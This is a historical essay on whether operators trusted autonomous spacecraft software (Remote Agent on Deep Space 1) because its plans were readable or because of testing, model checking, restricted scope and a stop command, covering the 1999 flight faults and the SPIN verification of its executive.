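# Did operators' authority over autonomous spacecraft rest on readable plans, or on verification and restricted scope?

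## How spacecraft are commanded and why operators might trust the software

A robotic spacecraft has no crew, so operators on the ground decide what it should do over the coming days, write those decisions as commands and transmit them by radio. For most of the history of spaceflight, the onboard software did little more than store the commands and issue them at the right moment. From the late 1990s, a few missions went further. Remote Agent, a NASA program, took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. According to Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, this was the first time AI software had controlled an operational spacecraft. The Earth Observing One satellite later flew with software that also drew up its own schedule of activities.

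This software was symbolic, meaning that its description of the spacecraft and the plans it produced consisted of explicit statements a person can read. Operators may have handed over control for that reason. Or they may have cared little about whether they could read it and relied on the usual safeguards for flight software: testing, hard limits on what it may do, and a way to switch it off. The answer matters for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, because nobody can read those in the same way.

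### From goals to commands

In traditional operations, scientists, navigators and engineers request activities such as photographing a crater, making a small course correction or recalibrating a sensor. The operations team turns these requests into a command sequence, a time-ordered list of commands that the spacecraft stores and then executes without prompting from the ground. The current *Design Principles* of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025), which flies many of NASA's planetary probes, still make stored sequences the primary way of commanding a spacecraft, with real-time commands as a second mode.

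*SEQ_GEN*, by Salcedo and Starbird, describes the ground program that JPL teams use to build command sequences. The user picks activities, which the program expands into commands. It then predicts how each command in turn will change the spacecraft's state (a switch goes on, the power draw rises) and plots the results on a timeline. Engineers on each mission supply the models behind these predictions and the flight rules, which are written operating limits that no command may break. A rule can flag a condition that lasts too long or not long enough, occurs too often, or arises before another condition has held for the required time. Violations appear as marks above the timeline. The user edits the sequence, the program recomputes everything, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

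An invented example shows what a person and a program each contribute. An orbiter has to photograph a crater and report home:

| Time | Command |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Camera heater on |
| 10:20 | Turn to crater |
| 10:32 | Camera power on |
| 10:35 | Take four pictures |
| 10:44 | Take four more pictures |
| 10:45 | Camera power off |
| 10:46 | Turn to Earth |
| 11:00 | Transmitter on |

Suppose the mission has three flight rules. The camera may stay on for at most ten minutes. Its heater must run for fifteen minutes before the camera comes on. The camera and the transmitter may never draw power at the same time.

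A person reading the list can see that the spacecraft will warm the camera, point it, take two sets of pictures, turn back and contact Earth, and would notice a gross error such as a turn to the wrong target. A checking program keeps a value for each relevant state, updates it at every command and compares it with the rules. The camera is on from 10:32 to 10:45, so the program flags a violation of the ten-minute limit from 10:42. The other two rules hold, because the heater has had thirty-two minutes and the transmitter starts well after the camera stops. Whoever added the second set of pictures probably didn't work out how long the camera would be on. Moving that set to 10:38 and the power-off to 10:39 makes the sequence pass.

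The commands pass the program's check even though none of them switches the heater off. No rule covers this mistake, so the program doesn't flag it, but an engineer who knows the camera may well notice it.

JPL had practical reasons to shift the checking and drafting of command sequences from people to software. Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues (1994), in *Automated Constraint Checking of Spacecraft Command Sequences*, call constraint checking tedious and expensive, and they devised a way to write flight rules that a computer could check. For GRAIL, a lunar gravity mission, Tech Briefs reports a script that runs dozens of checks on the output of SEQ_GEN, covering the content and order of commands as well as flight-rule violations. Software took over much of the drafting too. SAE's *Automated Sequence Generation Process and Software* (2007) describes a system that cut the time to produce a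 sequence from weeks to minutes. Operators thus grew used to sequences that no person had written command by command. People still made the final check, however. According to another Tech Briefs notice, operations staff review and sign a summary of each transmission before it goes out.

Teams also rehearse command sequences on a testbed, a ground copy of the flight computer with real or simulated spacecraft parts attached. During assembly and pre-launch testing, JPL requires every sequence to run on a testbed before it runs on the spacecraft. The rule does not cover every sequence sent after launch.

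"Flight rule" has a wider meaning in crewed spaceflight. NASA's account of the Apollo programme defines flight mission rules as agreements among managers, crew, operations staff and contractors on courses of action. The programme office could review and approve these agreements beforehand. The rules in SEQ_GEN are much narrower limits on commands. Both kinds let people settle disagreements in advance, when they have time.

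### Fault protection

Errors still get through. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes two that a command sequence can contain. One is a command that switches off the radio, after which the spacecraft may be unable to receive a correction. The other is a set of commands that turns on so many devices that the power supply fails and the computer loses its memory. Distance makes recovery harder. Signals from the Cassini probe at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, so if a valve had stuck open, the pressure in its tanks could have become catastrophic before the first warning arrived.

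Fault protection is flight software that detects dangerous states and puts the spacecraft into a safe condition. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), which sets out the practice behind Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini, divides the work between spacecraft and ground. The onboard software responds only where people cannot feasibly do so, or where a fault needs action within two weeks. Operators on the ground are always responsible for diagnosing the fault and restoring normal operation. The general response, called safing, ends the stored sequence, turns off inessential equipment and puts the spacecraft in a state where it can wait, typically for two weeks, with its radio link open. If a response has ended a non-critical sequence, the software should not restart it automatically.

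Before any planner flew, operators already let software override their commands while nobody was watching, but only on narrow terms. The responses were fixed in advance and, outside a few critical events, most left the spacecraft idle until it received instructions.

JPL did not require this software to catch operator errors, so that was left mostly to checks on the ground. Its 2025 rules, by contrast, require the spacecraft to protect itself against all incorrect commands, and against correct ones that come at the wrong time and would endanger it, use up its consumables or cut it off from further commanding. Irreversible steps need two independent commands. In JPL's example, a single stray command must not be able to start the landing software while the probe is still on its way to Mars.

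### Planning on board

A planner is software that turns goals into a schedule of activities, and an executive is software that carries out the schedule by issuing commands and monitoring their results. Both work from a domain model, an explicit description of the spacecraft and its constraints. In the crater example, operators would send only the goal of taking eight pictures of the crater before 11:00. Under the domain model's constraints, a picture would require camera power, camera power would require fifteen minutes of heating, and the camera and transmitter could not operate at the same time. The planner would search for a schedule that meets the goal and these constraints. The executive would then run the schedule, holding back the pictures if the turn took longer than expected.

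Pecheur separates the reasoning engine, which stays the same across missions, from the model, which engineers write for a particular machine. He thinks a developer should be able to trust the engine much as a C programmer trusts a compiler. But he notes that the comparison is imperfect, because planning problems are so hard that engines search by rules of thumb and can miss a plan that exists.

The traditional checks all take place before transmission, and each needs a finished sequence. If the planner makes its plan after the last contact with the ground, operators have no finished sequence to step through SEQ_GEN, rehearse on the testbed or sign for. They can still inspect the goals, the domain model, the program itself, and any sample plans the team generates on the ground from its best guess at the spacecraft's future state. The spacecraft could radio its plan down and wait for approval,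 which would let operators read it before it ran, but this would require a slot at a ground station and a round trip that Pecheur puts at up to twenty minutes each way at Mars. It would also give up much of the benefit of on-board planning, which lets a spacecraft react quickly and work when no link is available.

### Three meanings of "readable"

People who call symbolic software readable can have three properties in mind, and a system may have one without the others.

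The plan can be a readable list of named activities, times and constraints. Operators can veto it only if it reaches them before it runs. After execution, it helps engineers reconstruct what the software was doing and why, even if it arrives late.

The domain model can also be readable. Engineers can review it before launch, and since every plan has to obey the model, this is in principle a review of all future plans. In practice it falls well short of that, because planner models, as Pecheur describes them, are large sets of tightly coupled constraints whose combined effects are hard to grasp. A constraint that is too weak lets improper behaviour through, and one that is too strong may leave no behaviour possible at all. A single line such as "camera power requires heating" is easy to understand, but engineers are unlikely to work out what a few hundred such lines jointly permit by reading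 alone.

Finally, a machine can check the commands, as SEQ_GEN does, whether or not anyone understands the plan behind them. Pecheur reports that a JPL group checked about sixty logs from Remote Agent's ground tests this way. The group loaded the messages into a database, wrote the flight rules as queries and found no violations. Such a check requires a fixed vocabulary of commands with known effects and a correct model of those effects. It does not depend on how the commands were chosen, since the crater sequence would keep the camera on for thirteen minutes whether an engineer, a planner or a neural network wrote it.

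### Confidence and authority

Confidence is the belief that the software will work as intended. Operator authority is the power to decide what the spacecraft may do by itself, to stop it and to take back control. Operators may run software they only partly trust if they can limit what it can do and stop it, and they sometimes have to run software they cannot stop.

Critical events show most clearly why operators need confidence in the software. NASA's *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* defines them as events that must succeed for the mission to meet its goals, such as entry into orbit around a planet. In normal flight, a serious fault leads to safing. Under JPL's 1995 practice, fault protection must instead complete a critical event, even at some risk to the spacecraft. Because signals are also delayed, operators have almost no authority during the event and must rely entirely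 on their confidence in the software.

Operators' authority also depends on physical conditions. A command to stop is useless unless the spacecraft has power, a working receiver and an antenna with some view of Earth, which is why the safing rules put a radio uplink directly after the safety of the hardware. The stop mechanism can also be faulty. *Initialization*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, reports that the investigation board traced the loss of the Lewis spacecraft to a flawed safe mode. The board found that the error became fatal because the operations team relied on that unproven mode and did not monitor the spacecraft adequately early in the mission. An off switch therefore lets operators trust a simpler mechanism instead of a complicated program, but they still have to test that mechanism.

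### What operators could have relied on

Eight candidates recur in the history of these missions. They differ in whether they mainly support confidence or authority.

| Source of trust | What it amounts to | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | People can inspect the plan or the domain model | Confidence; authority too, if they see the plan in time to stop it |
| Formal verification | A proof, or an automatic search of every reachable state, finds that a model of the program never breaks a stated property | Confidence |
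| Simulation and testing | The software runs through many cases on a simulator or testbed | Confidence |
| Flight rules | Written limits hold whoever or whatever issues the command | Authority, where something enforces them |
| Restricted scope | The software may control only certain actions, subsystems and periods | Authority |
| Known physics | Engineers can predict what a command will do to the spacecraft | Confidence |
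| Off switch | Operators or fault protection can stop the software and fall back on stored sequences | Authority |
| Track record | Operation without serious failure accumulates | Confidence |

Confidence in flight software usually comes from testing, but autonomous software is harder to test. Pecheur explains that conventional control software consists mostly of separate routines that operators activate one at a time, so a tester can connect to the command channel and exercise each one. An autonomous controller reacts on board to combinations of events, and the number of combinations multiplies as the system grows. Its concurrent parts can also interleave differently from run to run, so the same inputs may produce different behaviour, and passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Formal verification covers many more cases, but it checks a simplified model of the program, so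 its results are only as reliable as the model is accurate.

The other reasons to trust the software depend on known physics. SEQ_GEN can predict a spacecraft's state only because power, temperature and pointing follow well-understood laws and little in deep space interferes with them. Where conditions are less predictable, engineers add margin. Some probes slow down by dipping repeatedly through a planet's upper atmosphere, whose density varies. At launch, JPL requires these vehicles to be able to withstand at least one and a half times the peak heating rate in the design. The requirement is considerably higher at the early reviews.

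A track record has an obvious drawback for a first flight, since there isn't one.

Most of the missions had most of these eight at once, so listing what each mission had would not show which of the eight persuaded anyone. Four questions are more useful for telling them apart.

If nobody could read the plan before it ran, its readability cannot have been a condition of running it, although a readable domain model may still have helped.

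The approvers' demands are evidence of what they thought was missing, though a review board may ask for a test out of habit.

What teams refused or skipped can show what their trust depended on. If a team dropped a safeguard under schedule pressure and flew without it, that safeguard was not essential to its decision to fly. Such choices can leave written records. At JPL today, a standard waiver of a design requirement needs a written technical justification and the approval of nine office-holders, including the project manager, the chief engineer and the safety authority.

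After a failure, operators might correct the fault and rerun the tests, narrow what the software may control, or ask for better explanations of its choices. Each response points to a different source of trust. But a team with only a few days of flight time left may restart the software because it won't have another chance, regardless of how much it still trusts the program.

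## What Deep Space 1 required before Remote Agent took control, 1996–1999

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One of them was Remote Agent, which JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center developed together. It had a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program called Livingstone, which compared commands with sensor readings to infer which components were working and suggested a repair when one failed. If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the fault.

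Operators had to supply very little. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours. The planner derived the rest from its domain model. For example, to determine the orbit, the spacecraft had to turn to point its camera at asteroids and photograph them. A finished plan contained 15 to 25 activities for the executive and roughly a hundred constraints, and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute on board.

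The domain model encoded the mission's flight rules as statements, and the planner built the schedule from them. One statement required engine standby before and after every period of thrust, constant spacecraft pointing throughout, and 2,416 watts of reserved power. Bernard and colleagues argue that mission engineers can verify rules in this form much more easily than rules buried in ordinary flight code.

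### From flight software to a six-day experiment

Remote Agent's role was larger at first. After a six-month prototype in 1995, the Deep Space 1 project chose it as part of the software that would fly the mission. From December 1995, its developers worked inside the flight software team and modelled activities for both the asteroid encounter and cruise, the long quiet stretch between encounters.

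In March 1997 the project overhauled its software, adopting that of Mars Pathfinder, a lander then on its way to Mars. It reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days during cruise. Bernard and colleagues give no reason for the overhaul. One reason may have been that Pathfinder's software had begun to build a track record and Remote Agent had none, but the project may equally have been short of time or money. The new role made a failure less serious, because a spacecraft that stalls in cruise can usually wait for help, whereas it gets only one pass at an asteroid.

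The developers also lost touch with the flight team they had to convince, because the project told them to keep contact to a minimum. They agreed the software interfaces with that team in late 1997 and had no other significant contact with it until February 1999. At a review in September 1998, they had their first chance to show the project their progress and explain how they expected the software to behave in flight. Operators therefore had little time to gain trust in Remote Agent by getting used to its plans.

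The experiment had a narrow scope. Remote Agent commanded the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches, and left everything else to the conventional flight software. Its domain model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and the goals narrowed these to turns that pointed the antenna at Earth or the camera at an asteroid. No plan could use more power than the operations team specified as available. Livingstone also monitored some switches that Remote Agent did not control, so that it could request an end to the experiment if the power system entered a state outside its scope.

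Two months before the flight, the project added two restrictions. It did not want the software to switch the camera off after each use, because it worried about thermal effects. It also capped thrusting at about twelve hours, because Deep Space 1 had to stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The six-day scenario included about four days of thrust and three camera switch-offs, so the team replaced it with a two-day scenario. The team had already planned to simulate a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, to see whether Remote Agent could plan around it. To enforce the camera restriction, they left this simulated fault in place for the whole run, so Remote Agent could never turn the camera off.

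### The manager and the stop command

The chief safeguard was the RAX (Remote Agent Experiment) Manager, a small program outside Remote Agent that engineers loaded before launch as part of the ordinary flight software. Every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through it. It responded to three commands. "Start" unpacked Remote Agent from a compressed file and ran it, "stop" ended it cleanly at the close of the experiment, and "abort" killed it if something went wrong. When Remote Agent was not running, the manager discarded any message meant for it, so the other programs worked the same way in either case.

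Controllers on the ground could disable Remote Agent with a single command, and so could the spacecraft's own fault protection. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a manager program would cut off Remote Agent's communication with the flight software and then shut it down. Even if Remote Agent failed to exit, it could no longer command anything. They write that this tight control was important in convincing the project that ground controllers could easily recover the spacecraft. This is the most direct link in the developers' accounts between a particular safeguard and the project's consent, and it concerns authority over the spacecraft more than confidence in Remote Agent.

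Fault protection stayed active throughout. The team set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly below those of fault protection so that Remote Agent would respond first. If Remote Agent did not clear a fault quickly enough, fault protection would end the experiment and handle the fault.

The team reasoned that, with the stop command in place, Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft only by using up memory, computing time or radio bandwidth, or by issuing an improper command. Remote Agent got a quarter of the spacecraft's memory and a very low priority on the processor, just below the ordinary command sequencer. The team also ran a script that used up resources to check that the spacecraft would survive.

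Improper commands were harder to rule out. Engineers responsible for each subsystem reviewed execution traces, detailed logs of what the software did during a run. The traces came from nominal scenarios, the runs the team expected to see in flight, under conditions as close to flight as possible. Programs also checked logs for flight-rule violations, and Pecheur describes about sixty such logs.

This review made readability matter to the approval. A power engineer could judge from a trace whether the switching was safe without learning how the planner had arrived at it. But the engineers were reading records of rehearsals, which any controller can produce. Traces of the expected runs also could not cover a plan the software might devise after an unforeseen fault.

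### A pyramid of testbeds

Nobody could test Remote Agent in every situation it might meet, so Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, proposed testing selected scenarios and checking the models. The team ran many tests on crude simulators and a few on near-copies of the spacecraft. Four engineers working half-time spent six months on the formal tests.

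| Testbed | What it consisted of | Processor speed relative to flight | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Simulators written by the Remote Agent team | 35 times | 269 planner cases, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | The same simulators; Radbed had the flight type of processor | 7 times (Babybed), equal (Radbed) | Over 300, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Flight type of processor and Deep Space 1's official simulators | Equal | 10 |
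| Hotbench | As Papabed, with spare flight hardware attached | Equal | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Similar to Hotbench, the closest to the spacecraft | Equal | 2 |

The best testbeds were scarce, in high demand and difficult to configure, and they could not run faster than real time. The team ran only ten tests in four weeks on the Hotbench. Simpler testbeds could skip idle periods, which cut a six-day scenario to less than an hour.

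Testing mostly on the less realistic testbeds works only if the results still hold on the more realistic ones. The team argued that they would, because Remote Agent exchanged messages with the flight software through the same interfaces on every testbed, and the range of possible responses was the same. Only the realism of the responses improved. So the team tried a wide range of faults on the Babybed and Radbed, six likely or high-impact faults on the Papabed, and mostly the expected runs at higher levels. The six Papabed cases turned up no bugs.

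The argument was sounder for some parts of the software than for others. A planner takes a problem and returns an answer, and it hardly depends on timing elsewhere in the computer, so a workstation is a fair place to test it. The executive runs many concurrent tasks, and Bernard and colleagues found that errors in its models tended to surface each time the team moved to a more realistic testbed. Remote Agent first ran with the actual flight software in November 1998, about six months before the flight. Problem reports continued at a high rate afterwards, with 91 between January and April 1999.

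Nayak and colleagues report over 800 bugs found and fixed in six months. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, 233 of them about the planner. The difference may come from bugs that developers fixed without filing a report, a practice Nayak and colleagues say was common during integration.

### What the planner tests covered and missed

The planner needed special attention because, as Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, people had no opportunity to intervene between the moment it finished a plan and the moment the executive began to carry it out. During the run, telemetry reported each activity as the executive started it. The plan files reached Earth with the logs after the experiment, so permission to run a plan could not have depended on anyone reading it first.

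A planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or by producing none within its time limit. To catch wrong plans, the team wrote a small set of requirements in English, had spacecraft engineers review them for completeness and accuracy, and translated them into formal logic. A program then checked every test plan against them. A second automatic check confirmed that the planner had obeyed its own domain model, but that check alone would have missed mistakes in the model. The engineers' judgement therefore entered the tests through a short English document that would have been just as useful for testing a planner whose workings nobody could read. Smith and colleagues concede that the requirements might have been incomplete, or the translation wrong.

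Choosing the test cases was the harder job. The planner had billions of possible inputs. The testers described them with twenty parameters, such as the plan's start time, the thrust level, the camera's condition and how long a turn would take, and picked a few values for each. They generated cases by the "all-pairs" method, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. The number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a system with eighty parameters needs just a few hundred cases.

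Testing every pair of input values can miss a failure that depends on three inputs. Suppose a planner has three inputs, each either high or low. Four of the eight possible combinations, one with all three inputs low and three with exactly two high, are enough to cover every pair. If the planner fails only when all three inputs are high, these four tests miss the failure.

Deep Space 1's planner had a bug that appeared only when a particular equation held between three durations: the time the ion engine took to start up, the time until the next session of asteroid photographs, and the time needed to turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. The testers had not derived their cases from the structure of the domain model, so their tests did not target values that satisfied the equation. The team found the bug by luck during integration.

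The choice of test values also caused trouble. Testers picked them largely by intuition and tried turn durations of no more than 20 minutes, though real turns could take over an hour.

To supplement the pairs, the testers ran simpler cases that changed one parameter at a time from the expected scenario. Together, the two sets caught 88% of the known bugs that led to a wrong plan or no plan, but only about half of the known bugs in the interfaces and the search engine. These percentages count only bugs that were found, and Smith and colleagues say they have no objective measure of how reliable the delivered planner was.

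More cases would have helped, but people's time was the limit. A round of 289 cases took about six work-weeks, of which running the tests took half a day. Most of the effort went into updating the cases after each change to the software and working out why a case had failed. (Nayak and colleagues speak of about 200 variations, so the accounts do not count the suite in quite the same way.)

The switch to a two-day scenario then undid part of this work. The six-day scenario had slack between activities, so the planner could fit in new tasks without reversing earlier choices. In the compressed version it had to backtrack, and on some problems it tried one partial plan after another until time ran out. From January 1999 the team filed 22 change requests for the planner over problems that the formal tests had not caught, most of them failures of this type.

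The team had no time to rebuild the test suite, so they concentrated on the most important variable, the time at which a fault might force the planner to make a new plan. There were 172,800 possible times, one for each second of the two days. Using their knowledge of the domain model, they identified by hand 25 times at which the structure of the resulting plan would change, and wrote 88 test cases at, near or between those times. The cases exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would find no plan at about 0.5% of start times, or about fourteen minutes in total.

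The project flew with that gap. A failure to find a plan was tolerable because the executive would already have put the spacecraft into a standby state, where it could remain indefinitely without harm, and the team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment from there. The 25 boundary times are also the best argument in the campaign for a readable domain model. People who understood the model could reason about where plans would change shape, and so replace an impossible number of tests with 88, but the people who did this were the planner's own developers.

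### Living with known bugs

Throughout 1998 the team looked for bugs to fix. From January 1999 each fix needed the approval of a Remote Agent board of senior team members, who examined the specific lines of code before voting. Closer to the flight, the Deep Space 1 project added its own board. The Remote Agent board received 66 change requests and rejected 18. It grew stricter with time, rejecting 8 of the last 20 and 6 of the last 10.

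Every fix changed software that had already been through several rounds of testing, and the team had less and less time to repeat the tests. The board could fly the modified program with little evidence that it worked, or fly the tested program and restrict the scenario and other inputs to avoid the bug. It often preferred to restrict the inputs. In some cases the team left an error in the domain model and wrote a flight rule to exclude situations where the error mattered.

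The model's readability made corrections easy in one sense, since an engineer could find the relevant constraint and change it. But Bernard and colleagues report that even small changes required laborious analysis and testing, because different parts of the model could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. By the spring of 1999, a correction could not be approved just because people could read it.

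### The flight, 17–21 May 1999

The team had planned to begin with a twelve-hour scenario designed to build the project's confidence. People would generate the plan on the ground and send it up, and the spacecraft would execute it without using the ion engine. The planner would work on board only after that.

The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May for the experiment. On 6 May a fault unrelated to it put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project then took back the third week to prepare for the July encounter, which left only the week of 17 May. It agreed to skip the twelve-hour trial and go straight to the two-day scenario.

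Nayak and colleagues call the decision to drop the twelve-hour trial strong evidence that the project had gained confidence in Remote Agent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because with one week left the alternative may have been to lose the more important experiment. The decision is still informative, since the trial was the only stage at which operators would have had the whole plan before it ran. The project kept the manager, the stop command and the limits on scope. It had also rehearsed the full two-day scenario on the Hotbench, with operators watching the main events from mission control.

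The run began on Monday 17 May, and within hours the planner's behavior surprised its developers. The day before, they had solved what they thought was the identical problem on the Papabed testbed. A ground display plotted the planner's progress against the number of steps it had taken. The line had been almost straight on the Papabed, but the line from the spacecraft had many more reversals, and nobody could see why. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that did not match the one on the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem in flight.

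The developers took this as proof that the planner could handle last-minute changes to its goals. It also showed that a forecast from a ground copy depends on every input file being the same. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort resembled the objections of autonomy's critics. They answered that although the planner had never planned this combination of pictures, they had tested how it planned each one. Whether that argument holds depends on how the pictures interact, which is where the all-pairs tests had been weak.

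The simulated camera fault, the new plan and the asteroid photographs went as expected. Then, at around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, operators noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, so they didn't stop the program immediately. They sent low-level commands directly to the executive to find out more about its state, and ended the run when they had enough information. By then the experiment had met an estimated 70% of its objectives.

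By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a timing error that left two parts of the executive each waiting for the other. The error had never appeared in ground testing, despite thousands of opportunities. The team wrote a patch, designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives, and tested both overnight on the Papabed in about ten hours.

At Wednesday's meeting the project accepted the new scenario but refused the patch, citing too little testing, even though the engineers knew the fault and could read the repair. The unrepaired program had been tested for months and, judging by its record on the ground, was unlikely to fail in the same way within six hours. If it did fail, the team had a procedure for achieving most of the objectives.

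The project approved the scenario only hours after it was written, which the developers again took as a sign of confidence. But the scenario was shorter than the failed run, used the same kinds of activity, and left the stop command in place. It was also the last chance to finish the experiment, so the approval is weaker evidence of trust than it would have been if months had remained.

The six-hour run took place on Friday and hit another fault. As the ion engine started up, a message confirming its state never reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record no longer matched the engine's actual state. The mismatch was harmless, and the run met the remaining objectives. The team had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Sending each value repeatedly would have solved the problem, but they had judged this outside the scope of an experiment.

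### What people could read

Seeing what the software was doing helped most with diagnosis. Remote Agent sent a short message for each significant event, and a display on the ground showed these as text the whole team could understand. When the engine stayed on, the team could see immediately that the program was still running but had stopped executing its plan, which ruled out both a deliberate abort and a single missing command. On Friday the team used the same display to narrow the fault to a message that either the flight software had not sent or Remote Agent had not received.

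A second display, which drew the plan as timelines and coloured each activity by its progress, worked less well. Its designers had not allowed for missing packets, and in flight it led to some wrong conclusions about how far execution had got. The public website came closest to laying out a plan for inspection. Visitors could step through timelines of Remote Agent's planned activities, though these did not reflect the software faults.

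Of the three parts of Remote Agent, the planner made the spacecraft team least comfortable. To reassure them, the developers ran an identical planner on the ground, fed it telemetry and used it to predict what the one on board would do. Comparing the two planners' behaviour built confidence. The developers also prepared a file of predicted commands and activities, which let people read roughly what to expect, but its purpose was to have the right specialists on duty.

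Bernard and colleagues called setting up Remote Agent's goals a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform. The developers of the planner, the executive and Livingstone had each modelled the whole spacecraft for their own component, so anyone who wanted to know how Remote Agent would command the camera had to ask three people.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Remote Agent's developers and testers, who had an interest in showing that the project trusted their work. They also explain the approval differently. Nayak and colleagues emphasise the manager, while Smith and colleagues, who ran the planner tests, write that the tests gave flight managers enough confidence to approve the flight. Both may be right, since the project could use the manager to stop the software and had reason from the tests to expect that it wouldn't need to. In discussing risk, Bernard and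 colleagues compare Remote Agent with fault protection and attitude control, which also act without direct commands, and say that confidence in all of them comes from testing.

In August 1997 the developers asked David Lehman, the project manager of Deep Space 1, what would convince the manager of a future science mission to adopt Remote Agent. He replied with seven sets of questions, including what the software would do to make a manager's life easier, how anyone would test it when ordinary flight software was already hard to test, and whether to use it for a whole mission or only for certain phases. None was about whether people could read the plans or the models. However, he was discussing a hypothetical mission two years before the flight, so his questions don't establish what he later required.

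## Model checking of plan executives, from 1997

The timing error that stopped Remote Agent on its second day in control was of a type that another group at NASA Ames had found two years earlier in a different part of the executive's code. The group had used model checking, which automatically searches every state that a simplified model of a program can reach. It suits software in which several tasks run at once, because it tries every order in which they can take turns.

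### How a model checker finds a lost signal

Suppose a spacecraft's computer runs two threads, which are tasks that take turns on one processor. The camera thread stores a picture in memory, then sends a wake-up signal. The compression thread checks whether a picture is waiting. If one is, the thread compresses the picture. Otherwise it goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. A signal has no effect if no thread is asleep when it arrives. The processor may switch threads after any step.

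A model of this program only has to record each thread's position. The compression thread has four possible positions (about to check, about to sleep, asleep, compressing) and the camera thread has three (picture not stored, picture stored, signal sent), which makes twelve combinations. The model checker starts from the initial combination, tries the next step of each thread, and records every new combination it reaches. It then repeats this from each new combination. In this example it reaches eleven of the twelve and stops.

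The engineer also states a property that must hold, here that the program never comes to rest with a picture still uncompressed. One of the eleven combinations breaks it, and the checker prints the steps that led there. This list is the counterexample:

| Step | Thread | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compression | Checks for a picture and finds none |
| 2 | Camera | Stores a picture |
| 3 | Camera | Sends the signal, which has no effect because nobody is asleep yet |
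| 4 | Compression | Goes to sleep |

No further signal is coming, so the picture stays in memory. If the camera thread also waits for the compression thread to finish before taking another picture, neither thread can continue, a situation called a deadlock.

The two threads can run in five different orders, only one of which loses the signal. A tester would see the failure far less often than one time in five, because both camera steps must fall between the check and the sleep, which are normally only microseconds apart. The usual repair is a critical section, which makes the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step. With that change in the model, the search reaches seven combinations, and all of them satisfy the property.

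The number of combinations multiplies with every thread. Ten threads with ten positions each can produce ten billion, so engineers have to leave out most of the program to make the search feasible. Pecheur notes that engineers can trace a counterexample back to the program to see whether it is real, but if the search finds nothing, some doubt remains, because a property that holds for four components may fail for five. For this reason, some people regard model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right.

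The Ames group used SPIN, a model checker for models written in a language named PROMELA. According to *Model checking for formal verification of space systems*, SPIN is fast because it turns the model into a C program that carries out the search. SPIN can also check that something eventually happens, for example that every picture is compressed. To do this, it negates the property and searches for a run of the model that satisfies the negation. If there is no such run, the property holds for the model.

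### The 1997 study of Remote Agent's executive

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* reports that in April and May 1997 Havelund, Lowry and colleagues applied SPIN to the core services of the executive, the layer that kept concurrent tasks from interfering with each other. A task that needed the camera on had to lock that condition in a table, so that no other task could switch the camera off. A database recorded which conditions actually held on board. If a locked condition failed, a background task called the daemon had to detect the mismatch and interrupt every task that depended on the condition. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed.

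The group translated about 3,000 lines of LISP, the executive's programming language, into 500 lines of PROMELA by hand. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and allowed only a few tasks and conditions. They did not prove that these simplifications preserved the program's errors, and they acknowledge that some may be missing from the model. The modelling took about twelve person-weeks over six calendar weeks. Pecheur's figure of a month and a half is probably the calendar time. The checking then took about a week. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and finished within twenty seconds.

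The group tried to verify that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that whenever a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it eventually stops. The attempt uncovered five errors.

One error broke the rule about locks. The daemon could interrupt a task while the task was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had guarded against interruption everywhere except during the release. Three errors broke the rule about stopping tasks, and one of these was a lost signal like the one in the camera example. The daemon compared its event counters, found nothing new and then waited. If a condition failed between the comparison and the wait, the daemon missed the signal and the tasks that depended on the condition kept running. The fifth error made the program run some code twice, which was harmless.

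According to Havelund and colleagues, the executive's programmers said that testing would probably have missed these errors and that the study had identified a major design flaw. Pecheur adds that the programmers considered four of the five errors important. Both accounts come from the people who did the checking, and the programmers gave their opinion before most of Remote Agent's testing had taken place. The flight later provided better evidence for the programmers' opinion.

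All five errors were in the executive's own code, and a good plan could trigger them. An operator could therefore have read every activity in a plan, and an engineer every line of the domain model, without finding any of them.

### The same error in flight

The task that failed in May 1999 ran a loop that checked whether an event counter had changed and, if not, waited for the next event. The check and the wait were not in a critical section. In flight, the event arrived between them, so the task missed it and went to sleep. The other task was waiting for an event that only the sleeping task could produce. Ground tests, including over 300 hours on JPL's flight testbed, had missed the error.

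Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study missed the fault. The study was meant to evaluate the technology, and the group had neither the assignment nor the staff to model the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study had ended. A model checker's result applies only to the part and version of the program that someone modelled.

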